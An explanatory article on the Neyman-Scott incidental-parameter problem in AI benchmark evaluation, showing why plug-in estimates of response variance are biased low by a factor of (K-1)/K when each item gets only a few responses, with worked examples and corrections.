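# Estimating Error Variance from a Few Responses per Benchmark Item: The Neyman-Scott Problem in AI Evaluation

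## What is being estimated when a model answers each item several times?

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, used to measure what an AI model can do. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same model may solve a task once and fail it the next time. Many evaluators therefore collect several answers to each question and report the average score. To estimate the error in that average, they may need to know how much the answers to a single question vary. A natural estimate of this variation is too small, however many questions the benchmark has. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described the general problem in 1948.

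An *item* is one question or task, and a *response* is one sampled and scored answer. N is the number of items, and K is the number of responses per item. K tends to be small. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes the nine evaluations behind the firm's main index. K is 1 in four of them, 3 in three and 5 in two, while N ranges from 40 science problems to 3,000 open-answer questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses a larger K and runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

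Here is a made-up benchmark with N = 5 and K = 3, where 1 marks a right answer and 0 a wrong one.

| Item | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Item average | True item mean (hidden) | True response variance (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
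| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Average | | | | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.114 |

The evaluator can see and average the three scores in each row, but can't see the two hidden columns. The *item mean*, μᵢ for item i, is the average score the model would get on that item over infinitely many responses. With right-or-wrong scoring, it is the probability of a right answer. The *response variance* is the variance of a single response around its item mean, which equals μᵢ(1 − μᵢ) for right-or-wrong scores. It is largest at item 3, where each response has a 50% chance of being right, and zero at items 1 and 5, where the outcome is certain.

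The *within-item variance*, W, or response noise, is the average of the response variances, here 0.114. The *between-item variance*, B, is the variance of the true item means, here 0.136. It arises because some items are harder for the model than others.

The model solves item 4 one time in five, so three responses will all fail about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). When that happens, the row shows no variation, and an evaluator who sees only the scores could not tell item 4 from item 5.

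### The variance of a benchmark average

Pick one of the five items at random, and then one response to it. By the *law of total variance*, the variance of that score is the variance of the item means plus the average variance around them:

Var(one response) = B + W

In the example this comes to 0.136 + 0.114 = 0.250, as expected, because a right-or-wrong score with overall mean μ always has variance μ(1 − μ), and here μ is 0.5.

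Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this decomposition to language models, calling B the "variance of the conditional mean" and W the "mean conditional variance". Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the same two quantities data variance and prediction variance, and Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, call them the epistemic and aleatoric components.

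Now average K responses to each item. Each item average equals the item mean plus the average of K independent noise terms, and averaging K independent terms divides their variance by K. The item mean is the same in all K responses, so no part of it averages out. An item average therefore varies around μ with variance B + W/K. Averaging over N independently drawn items divides the whole by N:

Var(benchmark average) = (B + W/K) / N

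Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, proved the same formula for right-or-wrong scores, with W written as μ − μ² − B. Adding items shrinks both terms, but adding responses per item shrinks only the W term, because repeating a question gives more information about that question but none about questions outside the sample.

The formulas here assume that responses are independent given the item, and that items are independent of one another. Zhou and colleagues point out that caching or drift on a provider's servers would break the first assumption. The second fails when a benchmark has many questions about the same passage of text. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark of that kind, Miller found that the standard error was three times as large when he accounted for this grouping.

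Miller's own worked example is simple enough to carry through the whole subject. Suppose that scores are right or wrong and that the model's success probabilities are spread uniformly from 0 to 1, so that an item with a 10 percent chance of success is as common as one with a 50 or a 90 percent chance. The mean of p is then 1/2 and the mean of p² is 1/3, which gives

B = 1/3 − (1/2)² = 1/12

W = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6

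With K = 1, the variance of the benchmark average is (1/12 + 1/6)/N = 1/(4N). With K = 2 it is (1/12 + 1/12)/N = 1/(6N), a third less. With K = 5 it is (1/12 + 1/30)/N = 7/(60N), a little under half the K = 1 value. As K grows, the variance approaches 1/(12N), so repetition can remove at most two thirds of the K = 1 variance.

Uniform difficulty is a fair approximation for some combinations of model and benchmark and a poor one for others. One way to compare them is the *intraclass correlation*, B/(B + W), which is the share of single-response variance that comes from differences between items. It equals 1/3 in Miller's example, where difficulty is uniform. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode and found values from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, models got about 80 percent of the problems either right in all five runs or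 wrong in all five, so even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14 percent. Zhang and colleagues drew 50 responses per item from four open models, and the standard errors they print for MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, imply correlations from a little over 0.2 for Ministral 8B to about 0.6 for Llama 3.1 70B.

Part of the gap between those two studies may come from sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Zhou and colleagues mostly used 0.3, while Zhang and colleagues used 0.7. For right-or-wrong scores, B + W equals μ(1 − μ), so a temperature change that doesn't affect the average score can only move variance from one component to the other. Wang saw this when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the variance came from differences between items at temperature 0.2 and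 from response noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. In Miller's example, setting the temperature to zero on a true-or-false test would round every success probability to 0 or 1. W would fall to zero, but B would triple from 1/12 to 1/4, and the evaluator could no longer reduce the variance by averaging several answers per item.

A small K is often a good design choice. If writing and checking a new item costs as much as c responses, minimising (B + W/K)/N under a fixed budget gives K = √(cW/B), a rule that Zhou and colleagues derive. In the uniform example W/B is 2, so if an item costs as much as ten responses, the best K is between 4 and 5. If new items are free, K = 1 is best. An evaluator who wants a precise score will therefore usually use many items and collect few responses to each.

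### These items, or items like them?

All of this treats the N items as a sample from something larger. An evaluator may instead care about exactly these items. A repeat of the evaluation would then use the same items again, differences in difficulty would not make the average fluctuate, and B drops out:

Var(benchmark average, items fixed) = W / (NK)

with W now averaged over the N items in hand. The *fixed-benchmark target* is the model's expected score on these N items. In the made-up table it is 0.50, and response noise alone explains why the observed average was 0.40. The *new-items target* is the expected score over the population from which the items are treated as drawn. The same average estimates both, but with different uncertainty. For Miller's uniform example with N = 100, the standard errors (square roots of the variances) in percentage points are:

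| Responses per item | New-items target | Fixed-benchmark target |
|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| K = 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| K = 5 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| K without limit | 2.9 | 0 |

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the two quantities "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy". NIST's summary of the report, *New Report*, adds that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

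The choice between the fixed-benchmark target and the new-items target depends on the claim. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, recommends the fixed-benchmark target for reporting a score on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, and auditing a fixed item bank. Ye recommends the new-items target when the problems represent a wider population of tasks, such as when asking whether a training method narrows what a model can reason about. Wang would restrict the fixed-benchmark target much further, to cases like a driving-theory test with published questions or a list of important open problems. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, likewise holds that almost all evaluation claims are meant to apply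 beyond the items used.

Published intervals often leave out B. For the safety tests in the *o3 and o4 mini system card*, from April 2025, OpenAI computed its intervals by resampling the attempts at each problem. The company warned that this method omits variation between problems and can make the intervals too narrow, especially when a problem's pass rate is near 0 or 100 percent and there are few attempts, as with item 4 above. One of the tests had 350 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. A reader can ignore B when estimating how often the model gets those 350 questions right, but not when judging whether it would be useful in a laboratory.

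The choice of what to estimate can change a ranking. Messing reanalysed the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. The published intervals account only for variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When the intervals also account for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the model, they overlap for all 16 pairs.

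Treating all NK responses as independent draws gives a variance of (B + W)/(NK) for the average, which is wrong for both targets. In the uniform example with K = 5, the interval is about 1.5 times too narrow for new items and 1.2 times too wide for the fixed benchmark. Zhou and colleagues found errors of about a factor of two in each direction on their programming problems.

The new-items target has its own difficulty, because the population of items is usually imaginary. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent public problems rather than a random sample, and they call it an idealisation to interpret their B as a population quantity. That seems right, and it applies to most benchmarks. Still, when the claim is about an ability, an idealised allowance for new items is better than none.

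The two targets also require different estimates from the data. For new items, an evaluator can divide the standard deviation of the N item averages by the square root of N. This *item-clustered standard error* accounts for the sum B + W/K without separate estimates of B and W. The fixed-benchmark formula includes W but not B, so the evaluator has to estimate W separately.

### Likelihood, bias and two ways for data to grow

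Maximum likelihood is the standard method for estimating unknown quantities. The *likelihood* of a candidate value is the probability of the observed data if that value were the true one. Item 2 in the table produced right, right, wrong. If its success probability is p, the likelihood is p × p × (1 − p), which is 0.125 at p = 0.5, 0.128 at p = 0.8 and 0.148 at p = 2/3. The likelihood is highest at 2/3, so this is the *maximum-likelihood estimate*. It is also the average of the three scores. Item 4 produced three wrong answers, so its likelihood is (1 − p)³, which is highest at p = 0. The maximum-likelihood estimate for item 4 is therefore 0, although the model's true success probability is 0.2.

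Every method misses the true value on individual data sets, so statisticians judge a method by two separate long-run properties. An estimate has *bias* if its average over many repetitions of the whole evaluation differs from the true value. An estimate is *consistent* if it converges to the true value as the amount of data grows.

An estimate can be biased and still be consistent. One example is the variance of N item averages when the sum of squared deviations is divided by N instead of N − 1. On average, the result is (N − 1)/N times the true variance, which is 20 percent too low with five items and 0.1 percent too low with a thousand, so the bias shrinks toward zero as items are added. Wang omits the correction on purpose. An estimate can also be unbiased but not consistent as N grows. The average of three responses to item 4 is unbiased because over many repetitions it centres on the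 true value, 0.2. Its standard error is √(0.16/3), or 0.23, whether the benchmark has five items or five million, because the other items carry no information about item 4.

It matters whether K or N grows. If K grows while N stays at 100, the same 100 item means are unknown throughout, and each new round of responses makes the estimates of all of them more precise. Any estimate of W that relies on the item averages becomes more precise too. If N grows while K stays at 3, the number of unknown item means grows as fast as the number of scores. A hundred items give 300 scores and 100 unknown means, and 10,000 items give 30,000 scores and 10,000 unknown means. There are still only three scores for each unknown mean, so the typical item average is no more precise with 10,000 items than with 100.

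Neyman and Scott called a parameter *incidental* if it affects only a few observations, as each item mean does. They called it *structural* if it affects all or infinitely many observations, as a response variance common to all items would. The usual proofs that maximum likelihood is consistent assume that the set of unknowns stays fixed as data are added. This holds when K grows, but evaluators tend to increase N, and each new item adds an unknown mean. From here on, "consistent" means consistent as N grows with K fixed, unless stated otherwise.

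Even at K = 1, when item averages are rough, the benchmark average is consistent for the new-items target because the errors in the item averages cancel over many items. W is harder to estimate. At K = 1 each item has only one score, so the scores alone cannot separate W from B. From K = 2 upwards, the obvious choice is a *plug-in estimate*, which uses the item averages in the formula for W as if they were the true item means. But this measures the spread of each item's scores around an average computed from those same scores.

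## Why does adding items fail to correct the maximum-likelihood estimate?

The average of a few scores shifts with the noise in those scores. If all three responses to an item happen to be poor, their average is poor too, and the scores lie close to it. Deviations from the average therefore understate response noise. Adding items doesn't cancel this error, because it is in the same direction on every item.

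### One instrument and many quantities

Neyman and Scott (1948), in *Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations*, called a series of observations "partially consistent" when it has a finite number of structural parameters and infinitely many incidental ones. Each incidental parameter affects only a few observations, however long the series, so no method can estimate it consistently. They therefore asked only whether maximum likelihood estimates the structural parameters consistently.

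In Neyman and Scott's Example 2, a laboratory uses one apparatus to measure many unknown, unrelated quantities, a few times each. The apparatus is equally precise throughout, and the laboratory wants to pool all its measurements into one estimate of the error variance, σ². Here σ² is the structural parameter, and the true values of the quantities are the incidental parameters.

An AI evaluation has the same layout. The model, with its sampling settings, is the instrument. Each item is a quantity to measure, the item mean is its true value, and each response is one measurement. Measurements of the same item can disagree. On *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark of 200 multiple-choice questions for agents that use a scientific simulator, one configuration of GPT-5.1 answered every question four times and gave both right and wrong answers to 118 of them.

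The comparison with Example 2 is weakest on precision, because the apparatus there has a single error variance, whereas a model may answer one question the same way every time and give varying answers to the next. The derivation is easiest with a common variance, because W then equals σ².

### The estimate for normal scores

Let xᵢₖ be the score of response k to item i. Suppose that it equals the item mean μᵢ plus independent noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the likelihood is

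ln L = −(NK/2) ln σ² − (1/(2σ²)) Σᵢ Σₖ (xᵢₖ − μᵢ)²

The item means appear only in the sum of squares, so the likelihood is highest when they make that sum as small as possible. The value of μᵢ that does this is the item's own average, x̄ᵢ. Putting the averages into the formula and setting its derivative with respect to σ² to zero gives the maximum-likelihood estimate:

σ̂² = (1/(NK)) Σᵢ Σₖ (xᵢₖ − x̄ᵢ)²

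This is the plug-in estimate of W. To find its expected value, split the squared deviations from the true item mean into two parts. For each item,

Σₖ (xᵢₖ − μᵢ)² = Σₖ (xᵢₖ − x̄ᵢ)² + K(x̄ᵢ − μᵢ)²

The left side has K terms with expected value σ² each, so its expected value is Kσ². An average of K scores has variance σ²/K, so the last term has expected value K × σ²/K, which is σ². That leaves (K − 1)σ² for the squared deviations from the item average. The estimate divides by K, not K − 1, and so

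E(σ̂²) = ((K − 1)/K) σ²

The expected value of σ̂² is below the true error variance by the same proportion whatever the number of items, N. As N grows, the law of large numbers brings σ̂² closer to that expected value, so adding items does not remove the bias.

| Responses per item (K) | Value the estimate converges to | Variance missing | Estimated standard deviation, as a share of the true one |
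|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.50 σ² | 50% | 71% |
| 3 | 0.67 σ² | 33% | 82% |
| 5 | 0.80 σ² | 20% | 89% |
| 10 | 0.90 σ² | 10% | 95% |

The maximum-likelihood formula is derived by assuming normal noise, but calculating its expected value requires only that responses be independent and have finite variance. If the response variance differs between items, each item's estimate is too low by 1/K of that item's variance in expectation, and the average across items is too low by 1/K of W.

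Maximum likelihood noticeably underestimates the error variance even with ten responses per item. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which each language model took on 100 personas and, as each one, answered 30 questions ten times on a scale from 0 to 5. That makes 3,000 persona–question pairs per model, with K = 10. The paper divides each pair's sum of squares by nine, the usual degrees-of-freedom correction. Dividing by ten, as maximum likelihood does, would have made every variance estimate 10 percent smaller, and adding personas would not have reduced the difference.

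### Two responses per item, with numbers

Suppose a model writes two essays on each of four topics, and a grader scores each essay from 0 to 100. The true response variance is 100, so a typical essay scores about 10 points above or below the true mean for its topic.

| Item | True item mean (hidden) | Response 1 | Response 2 | Item average | Squared deviations from true mean | Squared deviations from item average |
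|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 74 | 62 | 68 | 200 | 72 |
| 2 | 80 | 72 | 68 | 70 | 208 | 8 |
| 3 | 45 | 57 | 33 | 45 | 288 | 288 |
| 4 | 30 | 40 | 32 | 36 | 104 | 32 |
| Total | | | | | 800 | 400 |

An evaluator who knew the true item means would divide 800 by 8, the number of scores, and get 100, the right answer. The maximum-likelihood estimate is 400/8, or 50. In this made-up example, both totals equal their expected values, but totals from real scores would vary around them.

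Half of the loss comes from item 2. Its two essays scored 8 and 12 points below the true mean of 80, which pulled the item average down to 70, only 2 points from each score. On item 3 the two errors happened to cancel, so the average is correct and the item adds nothing to the loss.

With two responses per item, only the difference between their scores gives information about the noise, because noise that moves both scores in the same direction looks like a harder or easier item. *The Neyman-Scott ‘Paradox’*, a short worked note, therefore gives the K = 2 estimate as the sum of squared differences between paired scores, divided by 4N. The differences in the table are 12, 4, 24 and 8, so the sum of their squares is 800 and the estimate is again 800/16 = 50. The difference between two independent scores has variance 2σ², so an unbiased estimate would divide by 2N.

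### One lost degree of freedom per item

The deviations of an item's K scores from their average always sum to zero, so any K − 1 of them determine the last. Each item therefore supplies only K − 1 independent pieces of information about noise, because fitting its average uses up one *degree of freedom*. Across N items, fitting the averages uses N of the NK degrees of freedom and leaves N(K − 1) for measuring the noise, but maximum likelihood still divides by NK.

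If 300 responses all come from a single item, fitting its average uses up one of the 300 degrees of freedom, and the variance estimate is about 0.3 percent too low. If they come from 100 items with three responses each, fitting the averages uses up 100, and the estimate is a third too low. With 10,000 items and three responses each, the averages would still use up a third of the degrees of freedom, so the estimate would still be a third too low.

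A larger N makes the estimate more stable without reducing its bias. *An entropy-adjusted invariant likelihood for incidental parameters* (Zhang, 2026) gives the exact distribution of the corrected estimate, and the spread of the uncorrected one follows from it. In the essay example, with a true variance of 100 and K = 2, the maximum-likelihood estimate would centre on 50 with a standard deviation of about 7 at N = 100 and 0.7 at N = 10,000. The true variance is therefore about 7 standard deviations from the centre at N = 100 and about 70 at N = 10,000. An evaluator who repeated the whole evaluation would get similar estimates each time and could mistake that consistency for accuracy.

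### The slope of the profile likelihood

The same failure appears in the shape of the likelihood, and this version of the argument also applies to models with no simple sum of squares. If we fill in the best-fitting item means for each candidate value of σ², the likelihood becomes a function of σ² alone. Statisticians call this function the *profile likelihood*, and its highest point is the maximum-likelihood estimate of σ².

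Write Sᵢ for the sum of squared deviations of item i's scores from their average. The slope of the log profile likelihood, called the *profile score*, receives this contribution from item i:

−K/(2σ²) + Sᵢ/(2σ⁴)

If the evaluator knew the true item means, the sum of squares around them would replace Sᵢ. This sum has expected value Kσ², so the two terms would cancel on average at the true variance. Maximum likelihood relies on this cancellation. With more items, the average slope at the true variance would approach zero, and the peak of the curve would approach the true variance.

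With fitted averages, Sᵢ has expected value (K − 1)σ². The two terms no longer cancel, and the expected slope at the true variance is

−1/(2σ²) for each item

The log-likelihood curve is already falling at the true variance σ², so its peak lies at a smaller value. Each new item adds −1/(2σ²) on average to the slope at σ², which makes the fall steeper but leaves the peak in the same place.

In the essay example, the likelihood of a variance of 50 is about 2.2 times that of the true value, 100. With 100 items and deviations of the expected size, the ratio would be about 240 million.

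Dhaene and Jochmans (2024), in *Profile-Score Adjustments for Incidental-Parameter Problems*, sort models into three groups by their expected slope at the true value. In the first group the slope is zero, in the second it is a known amount that doesn't depend on the incidental parameters, and in the third it does depend on them. Normal scores belong to the second group, so the evaluator can subtract the expected slope from the equation and solve it again, which gives the usual corrected variance.

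Having many incidental parameters does not always cause bias. Dhaene and Jochmans give the example of Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, in which each group of observations has its own unknown rate and all groups share the same covariate effects. The expected slope for the shared effects is zero, so maximum likelihood estimates them consistently even with two observations per group. When they add covariates to the normal model, maximum likelihood also estimates the covariate effects consistently, and only the variance estimate is too small.

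### Why one response per item is not enough

With K = 1, each item average equals the item's only score, so every deviation is zero and the estimated variance is zero. Strictly speaking, the likelihood has no maximum, because it rises without limit as σ² approaches zero.

With only one response per item, no other method can estimate the error variance either. Suppose a model scores 40, 55 and 90 on three items. A model with no response noise would get these scores if they were exactly the item means. A very noisy model could get them if all three items had a mean of 60. If the item means can be anything, we can't distinguish these cases from the scores.

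Neyman and Scott noted that at least two measurements of each quantity generally appear to be necessary. To measure noise without knowing the item mean, an evaluator needs a formula whose expected value is the same whatever that mean is. The squared difference between two responses has this property. Neyman and Scott report that Abraham Wald had proved that, for a single normal score, only constants have it, and constants don't depend on the data.

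An evaluator therefore can't estimate response noise from the four evaluations in Artificial Analysis's index that have one response per item without assuming something about the item means. A second response per item makes an estimate possible. For the programming problems in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, two or three runs are enough to estimate both variance components, and the paper treats this as a better reason to repeat a benchmark than the gain in precision. However, the maximum-likelihood estimate is worse at K = 2 or 3 than at any larger K.

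### "Beside the point"

Dividing the sum of squares by N(K − 1) removes the bias, but the result is no longer the maximum-likelihood estimate. Neyman and Scott expected readers to find their example trivial because this correction exists. They answered that the objection is "undoubtedly true but beside the point", because they wanted to know whether maximum likelihood could be trusted with such data.

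In 1948, Neyman and Scott described maximum likelihood as an almost universal method, so appealing that people tend to apply it to new problems almost automatically. But mathematicians had proved its good properties only for data with a fixed set of unknowns. Example 2 is useful because the right answer is obvious, so anyone can see that maximum likelihood misses it. In a less familiar model, the same failure could go unnoticed.

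The right correction can also be hard to guess. Dhaene and Jochmans discuss pairs of exponentially distributed measurements with expected values ψ/λᵢ and ψλᵢ, where each pair has its own λᵢ and all pairs share ψ. The maximum-likelihood estimate of ψ converges to π/4 of the true value, or about 79 percent. An established approximate correction multiplies the estimate by 4/3, which makes it about 5 percent too high. The exact factor, 4/π, does not come from counting degrees of freedom. *J. K. Ghosh's contribution to statistics* (2008) also contrasts the easy repair in Neyman and Scott's example with the difficulty of finding one in general.

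Neyman and Scott's own method subtracts the expected slope from the likelihood equations. It works when that expected slope doesn't depend on the incidental parameters. They knew of no systematic method for the other cases.

Neyman and Scott were more surprised to find that a maximum-likelihood estimate can converge to the right value and still have a larger variance than necessary. In their Example 1, many laboratories measure one physical constant, each with its own unknown precision. Here the constant is structural and the precisions are incidental. The equation for the maximum-likelihood estimate of the constant weights each laboratory by its number of measurements, n. Using n − 2 instead gives a smaller variance in large samples whenever the laboratories took different numbers of measurements.

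Ten years before Neyman and Scott's 1948 paper, Wald wrote to Neyman about a similar failure, which he had found when fitting a straight line to points with errors in both coordinates. The problem later became a central concern in econometrics, where surveys often follow thousands of households or firms over only a few periods and each one has its own unknown level. "The incidental parameter problem since 1948" (Lancaster, 2000) surveys the work that followed Neyman and Scott's paper.

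Zhang, drawing on Lancaster and later surveys, describes three approaches that have grown out of this work. Some researchers keep the incidental parameters and correct the resulting bias, usually with guarantees that hold only as K grows. Others replace the likelihood equation with one that is less sensitive to errors in those parameters. A third group eliminates the incidental parameters, which works at any K but only in models with a suitable structure.

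Researchers still use Example 2 to test new methods of estimation. *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science* (2025) tests its proposed alternative to maximum likelihood on the example and quotes the statistician Lucien Le Cam, who called it "a more disturbing example".

### Is the method at fault, or the model?

Spanos (2013), in *Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model*, objects that the example is not evidence against maximum likelihood. He attributes the failure to the model, which he calls ill-defined because its number of unknown parameters grows with the sample. He argues that maximum likelihood was never meant for such models, and that even calling the result a maximum-likelihood estimate is misleading.

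Spanos also denies that one can treat σ² as the only parameter of interest and ignore the means. By definition, σ² is the expected squared distance from the mean, so an estimate of σ² that relies on estimated means depends on how accurate they are. Two observations per mean are never enough to estimate the means well. He even argues that the failure should count in favour of maximum likelihood, because it reveals that there are too few observations per mean. He would be suspicious of a method that gave a consistent answer in an ill-defined model.

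His remedy for K = 2 is to change the model before applying maximum likelihood. He takes the difference between the two scores on each item, which cancels the item mean, and divides it by √2. The result is a normal variable with mean zero and variance σ². However many items there are, σ² is the only unknown in the new model, and maximum likelihood estimates it consistently and without bias. For the four essay topics, the squared rescaled differences are 72, 8, 288 and 32, which average to 100, the true variance.

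Part of this is undisputed. Neyman and Scott wrote that the proofs behind maximum likelihood don't cover partially consistent data, and they used their example to warn against applying the method to such data without thinking. Spanos's advice to examine the model closely when the method fails is also sound.

Calling the original model "ill-defined" goes too far, though, because it assigns a definite probability to every possible set of scores for any number of items. With two responses per item, those scores determine σ² more and more precisely as items are added. Spanos's own remedy depends on the original model being well defined, since he derives the distribution of the differences from it. Zhang shows that integrating the original likelihood over all possible values of the item mean, with equal weight on each, gives the likelihood of the differences up to a constant factor. Zhang describes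 this as "the likelihood of a smaller experiment in which the incidental parameter does not exist", and the original model correctly describes the larger experiment.

The growing number of parameters can't be the whole explanation either. In the Poisson example from Dhaene and Jochmans, the number of unknown rates grows as fast as the number of item means does, and each rate is as poorly estimated, yet maximum likelihood estimates the shared effects consistently. Spanos asks why anyone should expect a consistent estimate in such a setting. The expected slope of the profile likelihood gives a reason, and it distinguishes the models where maximum likelihood fails from those where it works, which counting parameters can't do.

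His remedy is also limited. Taking differences removes the item mean because the mean adds the same amount to every score on an item. If an item's difficulty affects the scores in some other way, subtraction may not remove it. Dhaene and Jochmans show that in some models even the expected slope depends on the unknown incidental parameters.

An evaluator has another reason to keep the original model. The differences between responses can be used to estimate noise, but not how well the AI model did. In the essay example, adding 20 points to both scores on every topic would leave all four differences unchanged. The benchmark average is computed from the item averages, which Spanos's recast model discards, so an evaluator who wants both a score and its error variance still has to work with N unknown item means.

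## Does the bias also arise when answers are only right or wrong?

The variance estimate is too low by the same proportion for right-or-wrong scores as for normally distributed scores. The derivation differs slightly because the mean and variance of an item's scores depend on the same parameter. If a model solves an item with probability p, the item mean is p and the response variance is p(1 − p).

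### The same factor for right-or-wrong items

Let p̂ be the share of an item's K responses that are right. The plug-in estimate of the item's response variance is p̂(1 − p̂). This equals the average squared deviation of the scores from the item average, because 0 and 1 equal their own squares. It is also the maximum-likelihood estimate, since p̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate of p, the probability of a right response.

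To find the expected value, write p̂(1 − p̂) as p̂ − p̂². The expected value of p̂ is p. The expected value of p̂² is the square of that mean plus the variance of p̂, or p² + p(1 − p)/K. Subtracting gives

E[p̂(1 − p̂)] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/K = ((K − 1)/K) p(1 − p)

With K = 2 and p = 0.5 there are only four possible outcomes, so we can check the formula by listing them.

| Response 1 | Response 2 | Probability | p̂ | p̂(1 − p̂) |
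|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | | 1/2 | 1/8 |

The true response variance is 1/4. The plug-in estimate is 1/4 when the two responses disagree and zero when they agree. Each case occurs half the time, so the estimate is on average half the true variance.

The factor (K − 1)/K doesn't depend on p, so it also applies to the average over items, whatever their mix of difficulties. In Miller's example, success probabilities are uniform between 0 and 1. With two answers per item, zero, one and two right answers are then equally common. Only the items with one right answer, a third of the total, show any variance, so the plug-in estimate of W converges to 1/12, half the true value of 1/6.

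With right-or-wrong scores, the noise missing from the estimate of W is included in the estimate of B. The average of p̂(1 − p̂) and the variance of the item averages always add up to μ̂(1 − μ̂), where μ̂ is the benchmark average. In the five-item table at the start, they are 0.089 and 0.151, which add up to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Zhang and colleagues estimate W as μ − μ² − B, but they use the variance of the item averages for B, which gives the plug-in estimate. At their K of 50 it is only 2 percent too low, but at K = 2 it would be 50 percent too low.

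Wang measured the effect on real answers to MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. He treated 1,000 responses per problem from each of two models as the truth, then estimated the variance components from only five per problem. The between-item variance of the difference between the models' scores is much smaller than the response noise, so a fifth of that noise is enough to distort its estimate badly. Without a correction for small K, the relative error was about 70 percent, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

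### What the 1948 theory does not cover

Neyman and Scott assumed continuous observations, and in their Example 2 all the measurements share one variance σ². Right-or-wrong items have no such common parameter. Their only unknowns are the success probabilities pᵢ, which are all incidental parameters, and W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) across items.

Adding items therefore changes both W and its estimate. If the items come from a population, W converges to the population average of p(1 − p), and the plug-in estimate converges to (K − 1)/K times that average. The mechanism is the same one Neyman and Scott described in 1948, but a theorem about estimating a structural variance doesn't automatically apply to an average of functions of incidental parameters.

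Taking differences between responses only partly works for right-or-wrong answers. Zhang shows that the method doesn't require normal noise, but it does require that the item effect only shift the scores, and here a change in p also changes their spread. Two responses to the same item differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so their difference still depends on p. The squared difference has expected value 2p(1 − p), which is enough for an unbiased estimate of W but not for the exact distribution available with normal scores.

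This matters for judging how precise the estimate is. With K = 2, the unbiased estimate of W is half the share of items on which the two responses disagree. Suppose W is 0.05, near the middle of the range that Zhou and colleagues found for their 16 models, and N is 100. The two responses will then disagree on about ten items, and the standard error of the estimate is 0.015. The formula for normally distributed scores would give 0.007.

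### Why two responses are enough for W

Suppose that an evaluator has unlimited items but only two responses to each. Let m₁ be the average of p over the items and m₂ the average of p². These are the first two *moments* of the distribution of success probabilities. The evaluator will see the following shares of items:

| Right answers out of two | Share of items |
|---|---|
| 2 | m₂ |
| 1 | 2m₁ − 2m₂ |
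| 0 | 1 − 2m₁ + m₂ |

These shares determine m₁ and m₂ but nothing else about the success probabilities. For general K, the chance of each number of right answers is a polynomial in p of degree K, so the data determine only the first K moments. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) uses this fact to find the limits of what any method can recover.

W is the average of p − p², so it equals m₁ − m₂, and two responses per item are enough to identify it, but one is not. For example, a model might have a 50 percent chance of solving each item on one benchmark, while on another it always solves half the items and never solves the rest. W is 0.25 on the first benchmark and 0 on the second. With one response per item, the model gets about half the answers right on both benchmarks. With two, its responses disagree on about half the items of the first benchmark and on none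 of the second.

Tian and colleagues estimate m₂ without bias by taking the share of response pairs in which both are right, and averaging it over items. If X of an item's K responses are right, subtracting this share from X/K gives

X(K − X) / (K(K − 1)) = (K/(K − 1)) p̂(1 − p̂)

This estimate corrects the plug-in estimate for its expected shortfall, and it equals half the share of response pairs that disagree. Its average over items converges to W as N grows.

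Answering other questions about the items requires higher moments. Compare Miller's uniform benchmark with one where half the items have a success probability of 0.21 and half 0.79 (more exactly, 1/2 ± 1/√12). The first three moments are the same, so an evaluator couldn't tell the two apart even with three responses to each of a million items. W is 1/6 in both. But the model solves a tenth of the uniform items at least 90 percent of the time, and solves none of the other benchmark's items that often. The same limit affects pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, when k is larger than K.

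Tian and colleagues measure the error in an estimated distribution of success probabilities by how far, on average, the probabilities would have to move to match the true distribution. They prove that for any method, some true distribution gives an expected error above 1/(4K), however large N is. With five responses per item, this bound is 0.05.

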